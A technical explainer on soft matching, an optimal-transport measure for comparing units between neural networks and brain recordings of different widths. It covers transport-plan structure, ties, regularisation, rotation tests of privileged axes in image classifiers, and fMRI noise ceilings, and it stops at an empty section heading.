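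Two layers at distance zero can still differ. The tuning curves cover only the stimuli the researchers chose, and units that respond alike to 1,000 photographs may respond differently to others. If the researchers have normalised the tuning curves, the distance also doesn't reflect differences in the units' average response and scale.

### Computing the plan

Finding the best plan is a linear program, since the cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of the table. For widths of 64 and 512, it has 32,768 unknowns. Khosla and Williams point to the network simplex algorithm, which starts from a valid plan and improves it through a series of exchanges. Agazzotti, Chambolle and Royer describe the steps in *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026).

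The usual starting plan fills the table from the top left corner, putting as much mass in each cell as the row and column sums allow. For X and Z, this sends x₁'s mass to z₁ and z₂, x₂'s to z₃ and z₄, and x₃'s to z₅ and z₆. Of these six pairs, only x₁ and z₁ match a unit with its copy, so the plan scores 0.17.

An exchange moves mass around a closed loop of cells so that every row and column keeps its total. The first exchange moves 1/6 from x₁–z₂ to x₂–z₂ and 1/6 from x₂–z₃ to x₁–z₃. This pairs x₂ with its copy and raises the score to 0.33. A second exchange moves 1/6 from x₁–z₃ to x₃–z₃ and 1/6 from x₃–z₅ to x₁–z₅. Each unit of X now sends half its mass to its copy, and the score is 0.5.

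To test whether a better plan exists, the algorithm assigns a number fᵢ to each unit of X and gⱼ to each unit of Z. The sum fᵢ + gⱼ must equal the cost of every pair the plan uses and not exceed the cost of any other pair. If such numbers exist, no plan can cost less than the average of the f's plus the average of the g's. Here an identical pair costs 0 and an uncorrelated pair costs 2. Setting every fᵢ to 2, the g's of z₁ to z₃ to −2 and the other g's to 0 meets the conditions. The lower limit is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the plan's squared distance, so the plan is optimal.

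Khosla and Williams give the running time for two layers of n units as O(n³ log n), citing the efficient implementation in the Python Optimal Transport library. Doubling the width of both layers therefore increases the work slightly more than eightfold. The bound does not hold in the worst case for every version of the algorithm. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that the number of exchanges can grow exponentially on problems designed to be difficult, though the method is very efficient in practice. Agazzotti and colleagues call it the best practical method for this class of problems, even though others have better theoretical guarantees.

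A common alternative, Sinkhorn's algorithm, adds a term to the objective that favours spreading mass out. It finds an approximate solution in which typically almost every pair of units exchanges some mass. An exact plan with few nonzero entries makes it easier to see which units correspond.

Computing the correlations takes time too. With 1,000 photographs and layers of 64 and 512 units, the full table requires about 33 million multiplications. That is a small amount of computation for one pair of layers, but the whole calculation has to be repeated for every pair in a large comparison.

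### What wide networks lose

Soft matching removes most of the advantage that semi-matching gives to wide networks. This can be seen with a layer of 64 units and a layer of 512 that contain pure noise, so that every unit responds at random to 100 stimuli. A unit in the smaller layer has a correlation of about 0.3 with its best match among the 512, and this figure keeps rising as the larger layer widens. A unit in the larger layer has only 64 candidates, and its best correlation averages about 0.23. The soft matching score can't exceed either figure, so widening the larger layer further won't push it above 0.23. Chance matches can still raise the score above zero, so a comparison with rotated units remains necessary.

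A drawback of soft matching is that a small network wholly contained in a large one no longer scores 1. If each of 64 mutually uncorrelated units has one exact copy in a layer of 512, and the other 448 units are unrelated to them, the score is 64/512, or 0.125. The distance is 1.32, not far from the 1.41 between layers with nothing in common. The score would be 1 if the wide layer held eight copies of each unit. A low score between layers of very different widths can therefore mean either that the small layer's units are missing from the large one or that they are present among many unrelated ones.

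The same property can reverse a ranking. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, simulated a reference network of 100 units and two candidates. The first had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 noise units, and the second had 100 units, of which only 80 matched. Soft matching gave the first candidate 0.339 and the second 0.415, and the order reversed when they allowed some of the mass to stay unmatched.

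## Reading a soft match when the widths do not divide evenly

Soft matching produces a score and a transport plan, which lists the partners of every unit. These lists are easy to misread, as an example with networks of two and three units shows.

### Two units against three

Network X has two units, x₁ and x₂, with uncorrelated tuning curves a and b. Network Y has three units: y₁ and y₂ are both copies of a, and y₃ is a copy of b. Every unit in each network therefore has an exact counterpart in the other. Each unit of X has mass 1/2, each unit of Y takes 1/3, and one of the best plans is:

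| | y₁ (a) | y₂ (a) | y₃ (b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (a) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ (b) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Unit x₂ can place only 1/3 with its copy, y₃. Its other 1/6 must go to a copy of a, and their correlation is 0. The remaining three entries match identical units, so the score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6, and the distance is 0.58.

The score is a sixth short of 1 because tuning curve a accounts for half of the units in X but two-thirds of those in Y. When units of the same type are identical and units of different types are uncorrelated, the soft matching score is the sum, over types, of the smaller of the type's proportions in the two networks. Here that is 1/2 for a plus 1/3 for b, or 5/6. If Y had three copies of a and one of b, the score would be 3/4. A score below 1 therefore doesn't show that either network lacks a type of unit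 that the other has.

No choice of three units could have given a score of 1, because three equal masses can't be divided into two equal halves without splitting one. How far the score falls below 1 depends on the ratio of the widths. If X has 512 mutually uncorrelated units and Y has a copy of each plus a second copy of one, the score is 0.998. If Y instead has 768 units, with second copies of 256 of them, the score is 5/6 again.

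The partner lists can mislead even when the score is high. Units y₁ and y₂ have the same tuning curve, but y₁ receives all its mass from x₁, while y₂ receives half from x₁ and half from x₂. Anyone who took these shares to describe what the units respond to would wrongly conclude that y₂ mixes a and b and that y₁ does not.

### How many partners the widths dictate

Partners are easier to count on a graph. Its nodes are the units of both networks, and a line joins two units if the plan moves mass between them. The plan above forms a chain, y₁–x₁–y₂–x₂–y₃, with five units and four lines.

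If some of the lines in a plan form a closed loop, an exchange like those of the network simplex algorithm can move a little mass round it in either direction. The original plan is the average of the two resulting plans, so it is not an extreme plan, meaning a corner of the permitted region. Vayer (2026), in *On sparsity, extremal structure, and monotonicity properties*, proves the converse as well, so a plan is extreme exactly when its graph has no loops. At least one best plan is always extreme, and the network simplex algorithm considers only extreme plans.

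A graph without loops has fewer lines than nodes, so an extreme plan has at most Nx + Ny − 1 nonzero entries, as Peyré and Cuturi prove in *Computational Optimal Transport*. For widths of 64 and 512, that is at most 575 of the 32,768 entries.

There is also a lower limit, which applies to every plan, extreme or not. Loukaki (2022), in *Doubly stochastic arrays with small support*, proved that the smallest possible number of entries is

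Nx + Ny − gcd(Nx, Ny),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Etkind and Lev (2022), in *Support of extremal doubly stochastic arrays*, give a short argument for the limit. The graph consists of one or more connected groups of units, and each group exchanges mass only internally. If a group has p units of X and q units of Y, the two sides must have equal mass, so p/Nx = q/Ny. The smallest whole numbers that satisfy this are Nx/gcd and Ny/gcd, so there can be at most gcd groups. A connected group needs at least one line fewer than it has units. Adding up the groups gives the formula.

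Extreme plans are especially simple when Nx divides Ny. If we count mass in grains of 1/(Nx · Ny), each unit of X holds Ny grains and each unit of Y holds Nx. The graph of an extreme plan has no loops, so some unit has only one line, which must carry all of that unit's mass. Removing the unit and its line, then repeating the step, shows that every entry is a multiple of gcd(Nx, Ny) grains. When Nx divides Ny, the gcd is Nx, which is all that a unit of Y can hold. Each unit of Y therefore has exactly one partner, and each unit of X has Ny/Nx partners. With widths of 64 and 512, each unit in the narrow layer has eight partners.

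The table shows how much these numbers depend on arithmetic:

| Widths | Fewest entries in any plan | Most entries in an extreme plan | Separate groups when entries are fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 512 | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| 512 and 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 512 and 768 | 1,024 | 1,279 | 256 |
| 512 and 513 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

Two layers of 512 units form 512 separate pairs. If one layer gains a single unit, every extreme plan becomes a tree that links all 1,025 units. Etkind and Lev's results also imply that each unit in the narrower layer then has exactly two partners, whatever it responds to. The number of partners follows from the widths and provides no information about the unit. Sorting units into families by following the lines would not help either, because both layers would form a single family. With widths of 512 and 768, a plan can have the same number of entries as with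 512 and 513, but in 256 separate groups, each shaped like the example of two units against three.

A unit with two partners can still send nearly all its mass to one of them. Etkind and Lev show two extreme plans for widths of three and four. In one, each narrow unit sends 3/4 of its mass to its own partner and 1/4 to a fourth unit that all three share. In the other, a chain, the middle narrow unit splits its mass equally between two partners. With 512 and 513 units, the plan with one shared unit leaves 99.8% of each narrow unit's mass on a single partner, so it is almost a one-to-one matching. This plan is best if the wider layer has an exact copy of each narrow unit and one extra unit unrelated to any of them. In a chain of the same size, units near the middle split their mass almost evenly.

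The extra unit also greatly increases the number of candidates. Etkind and Lev count n!(n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ extreme plans for widths of n and n + 1, compared with n! strict pairings for two layers of n units. For n = 512, the first count is about 10¹³⁸⁵ times the second.

### Ties and near ties

Khosla and Williams note that the best matching is unique except in degenerate cases. The example with two and three units is degenerate, since swapping the columns for y₁ and y₂ gives a different plan with the same score. The average of the two plans also has this score:

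| | y₁ (a) | y₂ (a) | y₃ (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (a) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x₂ (b) | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

This plan has five nonzero entries, and its graph contains the loop x₁–y₁–x₂–y₂–x₁. Moving mass around the loop changes the total cost in proportion to the summed costs of the pairs that gain mass minus those of the pairs that lose it. If x₁–y₁ and x₂–y₂ gain mass while x₁–y₂ and x₂–y₁ lose it, the difference is 0 + 2 − 0 − 2 = 0. Mass can therefore move this way without changing the total cost until one of the shrinking entries reaches zero.

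All the best plans send 1/3 from x₂ to y₃, but only some of them connect x₂ to y₁. A solver that returns only one plan doesn't show this difference, and which plan it returns may depend on the arbitrary numbering of the units.

Exact ties should be rare in recorded data. One likely source is silent units, which respond to none of the stimuli. If the researcher represents them as columns of zeros, they are equally far from every normalised tuning curve, so their partners are arbitrary.

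Near ties are a more common problem. Suppose x₂ correlates at 0.01 with y₁ and 0.02 with y₂, while x₁ correlates at 0.99 with both. The best plan is now unique and sends x₂'s spare mass to y₂, but sending it to y₁ would lower the score by only 0.0017. With 1,000 photographs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.03, so another set of photographs could easily reverse the choice.

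Solving more linear programs can show which entries the data determine. These programs compute the smallest and largest mass that any pair of units can exchange without lowering the score by more than a chosen tolerance. In the exact example, with a tolerance of zero, the mass between x₂ and y₃ is always 1/3, but the mass between x₂ and y₁ can be anything from 0 to 1/6.

### Plans in which every pair exchanges mass

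The penalty that Sinkhorn's algorithm adds to the transport cost, known as entropic regularisation, removes ties. The quantity to minimise becomes

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε · Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

where Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between two tuning curves and ε sets the strength of the penalty. *Characterization of transport optimizers via graphs* (2023) explains that the penalty makes the problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution. As ε approaches zero, the transport cost approaches that of the original problem.

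The solution always has the form

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε).

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the positive numbers uᵢ and vⱼ by rescaling the rows and the columns in turn until both have the right sums. None of the three factors can be zero, so every unit exchanges some mass with every unit of the other network, however badly they match. With ε = 1, the plan for two units against three is:

| | y₁ (a) | y₂ (a) | y₃ (b) |
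|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (a) | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.016 |
| x₂ (b) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.318 |

The identical units y₁ and y₂ now have identical partners, which is an advantage over the four-entry plan. But the average correlation between matched units falls from 0.83 to 0.80. At ε = 4 it is 0.61, and it approaches 0.5 as the penalty grows and the mass spreads evenly. As ε shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches the five-entry average of the two tied plans. Scores from regularised plans are therefore comparable only if they use the same ε.

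Regularisation also makes plans soft when the widths are equal. For two layers of 512 units, an exact solver returns a plan with 512 nonzero entries, but Sinkhorn's algorithm makes all 262,144 entries nonzero. The softness then comes from the chosen ε, not from a difference in width.

Regularisation can have practical benefits. Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, aligned the units of two equally wide image classifiers and averaged their weights. Without retraining, the merged network classified 60.87% of images correctly after a regularised alignment based on activations and 24.50% after an exact one. The standard deviation over random seeds was 0.44 percentage points with regularisation and 5.66 without. This suggests that an exact plan can be sensitive to the sample of activations used to compute it. However, the merged network's accuracy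 is only indirect evidence about which units are partners, and it doesn't show that the many small entries in a regularised plan identify related units.

### Sharing mass and sharing a function

When a plan splits a unit's mass between two partners, the score compares the unit with each partner separately, not with their combination. In the earlier example, x = (y₁ + y₂)/√2, with y₁ and y₂ uncorrelated. If x is the only unit in X, and y₁ and y₂ are the only units in Y, the plan sends half of x's mass to each and the score is 0.71, even though a linear map from Y recovers x exactly.

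Now suppose that y₁ and y₂ are identical and each has a correlation of 0.71 with x. The plan and the score stay the same, but no linear map from Y can now explain more than about half of the variance in x. The same plan can therefore result when two units split another unit's function between them or when both are copies of one imperfect match for it.

The shares are the same in both cases because the widths alone determine them. With one unit in X and two in Y, each unit of Y must receive half of x's mass, even if neither has anything to do with x. But the correlation between the two partners is 0 when they are separate parts of x and 1 when they are copies. Telling the cases apart matters most for networks that may represent the same features in different mixtures.

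### Two ways of scoring the same plan

Khosla and Williams's soft matching score averages the correlations of matched pairs, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* uses the same score. Other papers use the transport plan to combine a unit's partners into a weighted mixture, then correlate the unit with that mixture. Wu and colleagues multiply one network's responses by the plan and report the mean correlation with the other network's units, using five-fold cross-validation. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* rebuilds each unit from a mixture that can include partners from several layers, and measures the correlation on held-out data.

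The two methods can give very different results. When x is the normalised sum of y₁ and y₂, the average of its partners is proportional to x, so it has a correlation of 1 with x. In the other direction, y₁ and y₂ each have only x as a partner, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with it. The soft matching score is 0.71 in both directions.

The averaged regression predictions of Thobani and colleagues are a third way to use the plan, with the share of variance explained (R²) as the score. This table compares the methods, with ordinary linear regression for reference:

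| Measure | Predicting x from y₁ and y₂ | Predicting y₁ and y₂ from x |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching score | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with the blend | 1 | 0.71 |
| Averaged predictions, R² | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Linear regression, R² | 1 | 0.5 |

The averaged prediction again has half the amplitude of x, which is why R² is 0.75. Thobani and colleagues found that soft matching predicted responses less accurately than ridge regression, a regularised form of linear regression, in artificial networks, mice and humans. This loss of amplitude may explain some of that gap, though it would not affect a correlation.

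On a fixed set of stimuli, if the weighted average of a unit's correlations with its partners is positive, the unit's correlation with the blend of their normalised tuning curves is at least as high. The covariance between the unit and the blend equals that weighted average, and dividing it by the blend's length gives the correlation. The length is at most 1 because averaging curves of length 1 can't produce a longer one. The less the partners correlate with each other, the shorter the blend is and the more the score rises. If the widths are equal and the plan is a strict pairing, each blend contains one unit, and the two scores are equal.

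Blending also makes the result depend on which of several tied plans the solver returns. In the example of two units against three, the soft matching score is 0.83 for every best plan, but the average correlation between the units of Y and their blends is 0.90 with the four-entry plan and 0.97 with the five-entry plan. In the direction from Y to X, the average is 0.95 for both plans.

The scale of the responses also affects the blended score. Wu and colleagues describe centring the responses but not scaling each unit to the same length. If y₂ varied ten times as strongly as y₁, the unscaled blend would be mostly y₂, and its correlation with x would fall from 1 to 0.77. A blended score from one paper is therefore not comparable with a soft matching score from another, even for the same layers and photographs.

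### What to report about a unit

The four-entry plan from the start of the section shows which numbers a reader needs:

| Unit | Partners | Largest share of mass on one partner | Correlation with each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (a) | 2 | 2/3 | 1 and 1 |
| x₂ (b) | 2 | 2/3 | 1 and 0 |
| y₁ (a) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ (a) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| y₃ (b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units x₁ and x₂ have the same number of partners and the same largest share, but both of x₁'s partners are copies of it, while one of x₂'s is unrelated to it. This difference shows only in the correlations.

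A unit's partner count should appear beside the count that the layer widths dictate. If every unit in a narrow layer has eight partners in a layer eight times as wide, the count is no evidence that each unit's function is spread over eight units. In a regularised plan, every unit of the other network is a partner, so the count is useful only if it is limited to partners above a stated minimum share.

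The largest share also has a ceiling. A unit in the narrower layer has mass 1/Nx, and each partner can receive at most 1/Ny, so the share can't exceed Nx/Ny. Both x₁ and x₂ reach their ceiling of 2/3. For a unit in a layer of 64 matched with a layer of 512, the ceiling is 1/8, so a match whose largest share is 12.5% is as concentrated as possible.

The correlations should come from stimuli that were not used to find the plan. The solver gives more weight to pairs that happen to correlate strongly on the stimuli it receives, so their correlations on those stimuli are too high on average. Wu and colleagues correct for this with cross-validation.

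A unit's partners can change even when the score on held-out stimuli is stable, because plans with different partners can have almost the same score. To test the partners, a researcher can find separate plans for two halves of the stimuli and add up the smaller of the two entries for every pair of units. The total is the share of mass that the plans place identically. For the two tied four-entry plans, it is only 2/3, although both have a score of 5/6. The same check is useful for rankings of units, such as those that Kapoor and colleagues derive from partial soft matching.

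## Whether units line up between ResNet20 and VGG16

Any two layers have a best transport plan, even if they have no units in common, so a plan alone can't show whether separately trained networks develop the same units. Khosla and Williams framed this question as two competing hypotheses. Under the convergent basis hypothesis ("tuning matters"), networks that start from different weights develop similar tuning curves. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis ("geometry is all you need"), they develop similar arrangements of images in activation space, but one network's axes are randomly rotated relative to the other's. Researchers call axes that recur across networks privileged axes.

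### The rotation test

If a network's axes are already arbitrary, rotating them again should make no difference on average. If they match the other network's axes, rotation should lower the soft matching score. Khosla and Williams tested this in three steps:

1. Draw a random rotation matrix Q, with all rotations of the layer's activation space equally likely.
2. Compute its fractional powers, Qᵅ = exp(α log Q), for values of α from 0 to 1.
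3. For each α, multiply one network's responses X by Qᵅ and compute the soft matching score s(XQᵅ, Y) with the other network, finding a new best plan each time.

In 64 dimensions, a rotation turns 32 separate planes, each by its own angle, and Qᵅ turns the same planes by α times those angles. The units are unchanged at α = 0, and at α = 1 each is a mixture of all 64. The draw includes no reflections, because a gradual rotation cannot produce one.

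An idealised case shows what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose both layers have the same 64 units, which are uncorrelated and equally variable. The score is 1 at α = 0, about 0.90 at α = 0.25 and about 0.64 at α = 0.5. At α = 1 it is slightly below 0.3, the best any pairing can achieve with random mixtures. If the second layer is a random rotation of the first, the score is slightly below 0.3 at every α.

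### Different seeds, architectures and training images

Khosla and Williams applied the test to early and late convolutional layers of image classifiers. They compared ResNet20 networks with different random seeds, ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) with networks trained on CIFAR-100. In all three comparisons, the score was highest for the original units and fell gradually as α increased.

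Only the comparison between ResNet20 and VGG16 needs soft matching. In the standard designs, ResNet20's convolutional layers have 16 to 64 channels and VGG16's have 64 to 512. This difference in width can lower the score, but it doesn't change with α, so it can't cause the decline.

Khosla and Williams plotted these results without stating the size of the drops. The 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues gives figures for pairs of networks that differ only in their random seeds. The table shows how much higher the original units scored than fully rotated ones, from the least affected convolutional layer to the most affected:

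| Network | Trained on CIFAR-100 | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6% to 51% | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | −3% to 35% | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 6% to 64% | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 2% to 35% | 42% to 90% |

The effect doesn't depend on training with labels, since rotation also lowered the mean score by 14.87% between two ResNet50 networks trained with Momentum Contrast, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Kapoor and colleagues also used soft matching to compare every layer of one architecture with every layer of another, and found that layers at similar depths tended to match best. They report rotated scores only for networks of the same architecture, so the curves for ResNet20 and VGG16 are still the more direct evidence that units line up across architectures.

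In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for privileged axes in several brain systems and in convolutional networks. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same modality. They also found that these axes require fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring, and generalise better under biologically realistic constraints. Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher had described the project in a 2024 preprint of the same title.

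### Alignment without shared units

A falling curve is evidence against completely random axes, but it doesn't establish that any unit has an exact counterpart. Suppose 64 uncorrelated units form 32 pairs, and a second network contains the same pairs, each rotated by 45 degrees. No unit appears in both networks, but every unit has a correlation of 0.71 with its best partner. A random rotation of the whole layer lowers the score from 0.71 to just under 0.3, so the test would correctly reject the arbitrary basis hypothesis.

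The scores of real networks are low enough to be consistent with such partial matches. In the ImageNet networks of Kapoor and colleagues, the worst-matched layers scored between 0.20 and 0.29 before rotation. A partner with a correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of a unit's variance. One possible reason for the low scores is superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have units and may mix the same features differently.

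### Sparse and non-negative responses

Rotation also changes the distribution of each unit's responses, and this alone could lower the score. After a ReLU, responses are never negative and are often zero. A random rotation mixes them using positive and negative weights, so the resulting responses can be positive or negative and are rarely zero.

Sparse responses make chance matches stronger. Suppose two layers of 512 units have nothing in common, and each unit responds equally strongly to 10 of 1,000 photographs, chosen at random. Two units that respond to two of the same photographs have a correlation of 0.19, and most units have at least one such partner among the 512 candidates. A unit's best correlation averages about 0.18, and rotating one layer lowers this to about 0.10. Here the drop comes entirely from chance. Scoring the partners on photographs that weren't used to match them removes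 the drop. Kapoor and colleagues did this in 2025 with five-fold cross-validation, but Khosla and Williams describe no held-out images for their rotation test.

Non-negative responses can cause a problem that held-out images don't fix. Suppose every unit responds more strongly to high-contrast photographs, so that any two units, in the same network or in different ones, have a correlation of 0.5. Every pairing then scores 0.5, although no unit matches any one unit better than the others. After a random rotation, about half of the resulting mixtures of units respond negatively to contrast. Their correlations cancel those of the other half, and the score falls to about 0.

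Real layers are less extreme. The rotated scores in the ImageNet networks were all well above 0, so a shared signal of this kind can't be the only source of similarity, but it could still explain part of the drop.

Results from transformers provide only indirect evidence. Kapoor and colleagues found no drop in vision transformers, whose recorded responses can take either sign. We would expect that if non-negative responses cause the drop, but also if ReLUs create privileged axes. The small drop that de Varda and colleagues found in language models can't come from non-negativity, because residual-stream responses also take either sign.

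Neither Khosla and Williams nor Kapoor and colleagues report a control that keeps the responses sparse and non-negative. One such control would rotate the values before the ReLU, then apply the ReLU to the mixtures with thresholds that make them active as often as the original units. A simpler check would compare the best plan with random pairings of the original units. In the contrast example both score 0.5, so no unit has a specific partner.

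Sparseness could also explain why units converge. Khosla and colleagues found that privileged axes keep the number of active neurons low. If two networks share a geometry, and only one set of axes makes the responses sparse, a bias toward sparse responses would lead both networks to the same units. A control that preserves sparseness would help distinguish real convergence from an artefact, because if the convergence is real, the original units should still match better than other sparse mixtures.

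### Rotating the best-matched units

An average over a whole layer could hide differences between units. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on increasingly well-matched units, using partial soft matching, which leaves a chosen share of the mass unmatched. They compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. A random rotation lowered the score in every convolutional layer and at every share of matched mass. They conclude that the alignment reflects true convergence of single units, not a statistical artefact of analysing many neurons together.

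The test doesn't fully isolate the best-matched units, because the researchers rotated the whole layer before matching it again, which mixed well-matched units with poorly matched ones. Suppose 10 of the 64 units in each network span the same subspace, but with randomly rotated axes, and the other 54 have no counterpart. The 10 best pairs have an average correlation of about 0.4. Rotating the whole layer spreads the shared subspace over all 64 mixtures, and the average for the 10 best pairs falls to about 0.3, even though the axes within the shared subspace were arbitrary from the start. Rotating only the matched units among themselves would avoid this problem.

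### Why a ReLU can make axes match

Khosla and Williams suggested that networks converge on particular axes because ReLUs act on each unit separately. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether such axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 networks both to classify CIFAR-10 images and to raise or lower one layer's soft matching score with the corresponding layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate than those trained to differ from it, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

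This evidence comes from an intervention, but it doesn't separate the effect of axes from that of geometry. A network can lower its soft matching score by rotating its axes or by changing the distances between images, and either change might reduce accuracy. Training networks to match a randomly rotated reference would be a more specific test. Nonlinearity may not be the whole explanation either, since Robinson (2025) found that the emergence of brain-like specialised neurons depends on properties of training, not strictly on architecture.

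Yamins and Nayebi proved that, under certain conditions, a ReLU fixes the axes. Let z be the values entering the ReLUs in one layer of network A. Suppose a map E, consisting of a linear map plus a constant shift, turns z into the corresponding values in network B, and another such map does the same in the next layer. Both maps must be injective, meaning they never send two different points to the same point.

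The theorem covers only axes that the task uses. For the task to use a ReLU unit's axis, the unit's input must be negative for some of the task's stimuli and positive for others, and the unit must have a nonzero outgoing weight. The next layer's values then have a kink, or change of slope, where that unit's input crosses zero, and this kink marks the unit's axis in the next layer.

The 45-degree rotation of two units illustrates the argument when z₂ stays at 1 and z₁ increases from −2 to 2. In network A, only the first unit crosses zero, so the next layer has one kink, at z₁ = 0. Network B's units receive (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, so its next layer has kinks at z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1. An injective linear map can't move or remove a kink, so the two networks can't be linearly equivalent in the next layer if they use these units, even though they are linearly equivalent before the ReLU.

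If both layers are linearly equivalent, the kinks must therefore coincide. Unit j of network A has its kink where zⱼ = 0, and unit i of network B has its kink where (Ez)ᵢ = 0. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so

(Ez)ᵢ = c · zⱼ, with c ≠ 0.

The two units respond identically except for scale and possibly sign. If c is negative, their correlation before the ReLU is −1, so they would lower the soft matching score even though they match under the theorem. Yamins and Nayebi also proved a version for softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, in which c must be 1.

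### The lower bound and its assumptions

The theorem guarantees that

share of A's units with a matched axis ≥ m(ε)/d,

where d is the width of A's layer and ε is the loss that A achieves on the task. The number m(ε) measures the difficulty of the task. It is the smallest number of used axes in that layer with which any network of the same architecture can reach a loss of ε or less. If a task requires 48 used axes and the layer has 64 units, at least three-quarters of the units must have a match.

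Real networks satisfy the conditions only approximately. For these, Yamins and Nayebi fix a standard of accuracy, θ, and bound the share of units that match at least that well:

share ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d).

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the root-mean-square errors of the linear maps in the two layers, ‖W‖ is the size of B's weights between them, and κ depends on θ and the set of networks considered. As the errors approach zero, the bound approaches m(ε)/d. Yamins and Nayebi calculated neither κ nor m(ε) for any trained network, so the bound cannot yet be compared numerically with the rotation results. They argue that m(ε) is often a substantial fraction of the width, since larger models keep improving, and suggest estimating it by pruning units or narrowing a layer.

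Linear equivalence in two layers is also a strong assumption. Yamins and Nayebi show that it can follow from the task if the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant. Linear equivalence in a late layer then forces the axes to match in the layer before it, and so on back through the network. The result holds for all parameter settings except a set of measure zero, but trained parameters aren't chosen at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptions.

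Kapoor and colleagues (2025) give the task a smaller role than Yamins and Nayebi do. They attribute the early convergence of the networks' geometry largely to shared input statistics and architecture, and less to the final solution of the task. But the theorem doesn't depend on why two layers are linearly equivalent, so this early convergence could satisfy its premise, and the task's use of the ReLUs could still determine the axes.

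The theory predicts that transformers have privileged axes in the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit, and in a different form in the attention heads. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so its axes need not match. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who recorded the residual stream, found no effect in vision transformers. Applying the rotation test to the feed-forward units of the same models would check this explanation.

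### What the theorem implies for unequal widths

The theorem also applies when network B is wider than network A, but not when B is narrower, because a linear map from 512 dimensions to 64 always sends some different points to the same point.

Yamins and Nayebi count duplicate axes once, whereas soft matching gives every copy its own mass. Suppose a layer of 64 mutually uncorrelated units corresponds to a layer of 512 that contains one copy each of 63 of those units and 449 copies of the remaining one. Every axis has a match, so the layers are perfectly aligned in the sense of the theorem, but their soft matching score is only 63/512 + 1/64, or 0.14.

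The bound also leaves a gap for the wider layer's surplus units, because it is a share of the narrower layer's units and sets no minimum for the wider layer. The exact theorem requires a linear map from ResNet20 that produces all of VGG16's responses, so it doesn't apply if VGG16 has features that no weighted sum of ResNet20's units can reproduce. In the approximate version, such features add to the errors ω₁ and ω₂ and weaken the guarantee, even if every ResNet20 unit has an exact copy in VGG16. Yamins and Nayebi leave corresponding results for soft matching to future work.

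## Telling vision models and brain areas apart

Soft matching can also compare an artificial network with a brain, even though the number of recorded units rarely equals the width of a layer. Neuroscientists make such comparisons to find out which models represent images as the brain does. A similarity measure helps with this only if it gives different scores to models that work differently. Linear predictivity, a standard measure in the field, often gives them similar scores.

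In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with a brain region that supports object recognition. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. Fitting that improves the match this much can mask differences between the networks. In *What can 1.8 billion regressions tell us* (2022), Conwell, Prince and colleagues tested 224 models and found that qualitatively different architectures predicted high-level visual responses about equally well.

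### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most of the comparisons below use the Natural Scenes Dataset, described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* by Allen, St-Yves and colleagues. The dataset contains functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions and reported whether they had seen each one before. The plan was to show every photograph three times and to show 1,000 of them to all eight people. Only four participants completed all 40 sessions, so many studies use only those four.

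Even three viewings leave a lot of noise. The noise ceiling is the share of a voxel's variance that comes from the photographs, and therefore the most that any model could explain:

noise ceiling = q² / (q² + 1/n),

where q is the voxel's signal-to-noise ratio for one viewing and n is the number of viewings. In visual cortex the ceiling averages 36% for three viewings. The same voxel would have a ceiling of 16% after one viewing and 65% after ten.

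A model unit that reproduced such a voxel's true tuning exactly would have a correlation of 0.60 with the recorded responses. Two such voxels with the same true tuning in different people would have an expected correlation of 0.36. A soft matching score of 0.3 between two brains can therefore indicate much closer agreement than the same score between two artificial networks. Researchers can correct for the noise or exclude unreliable voxels.

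### Four models and three visual streams

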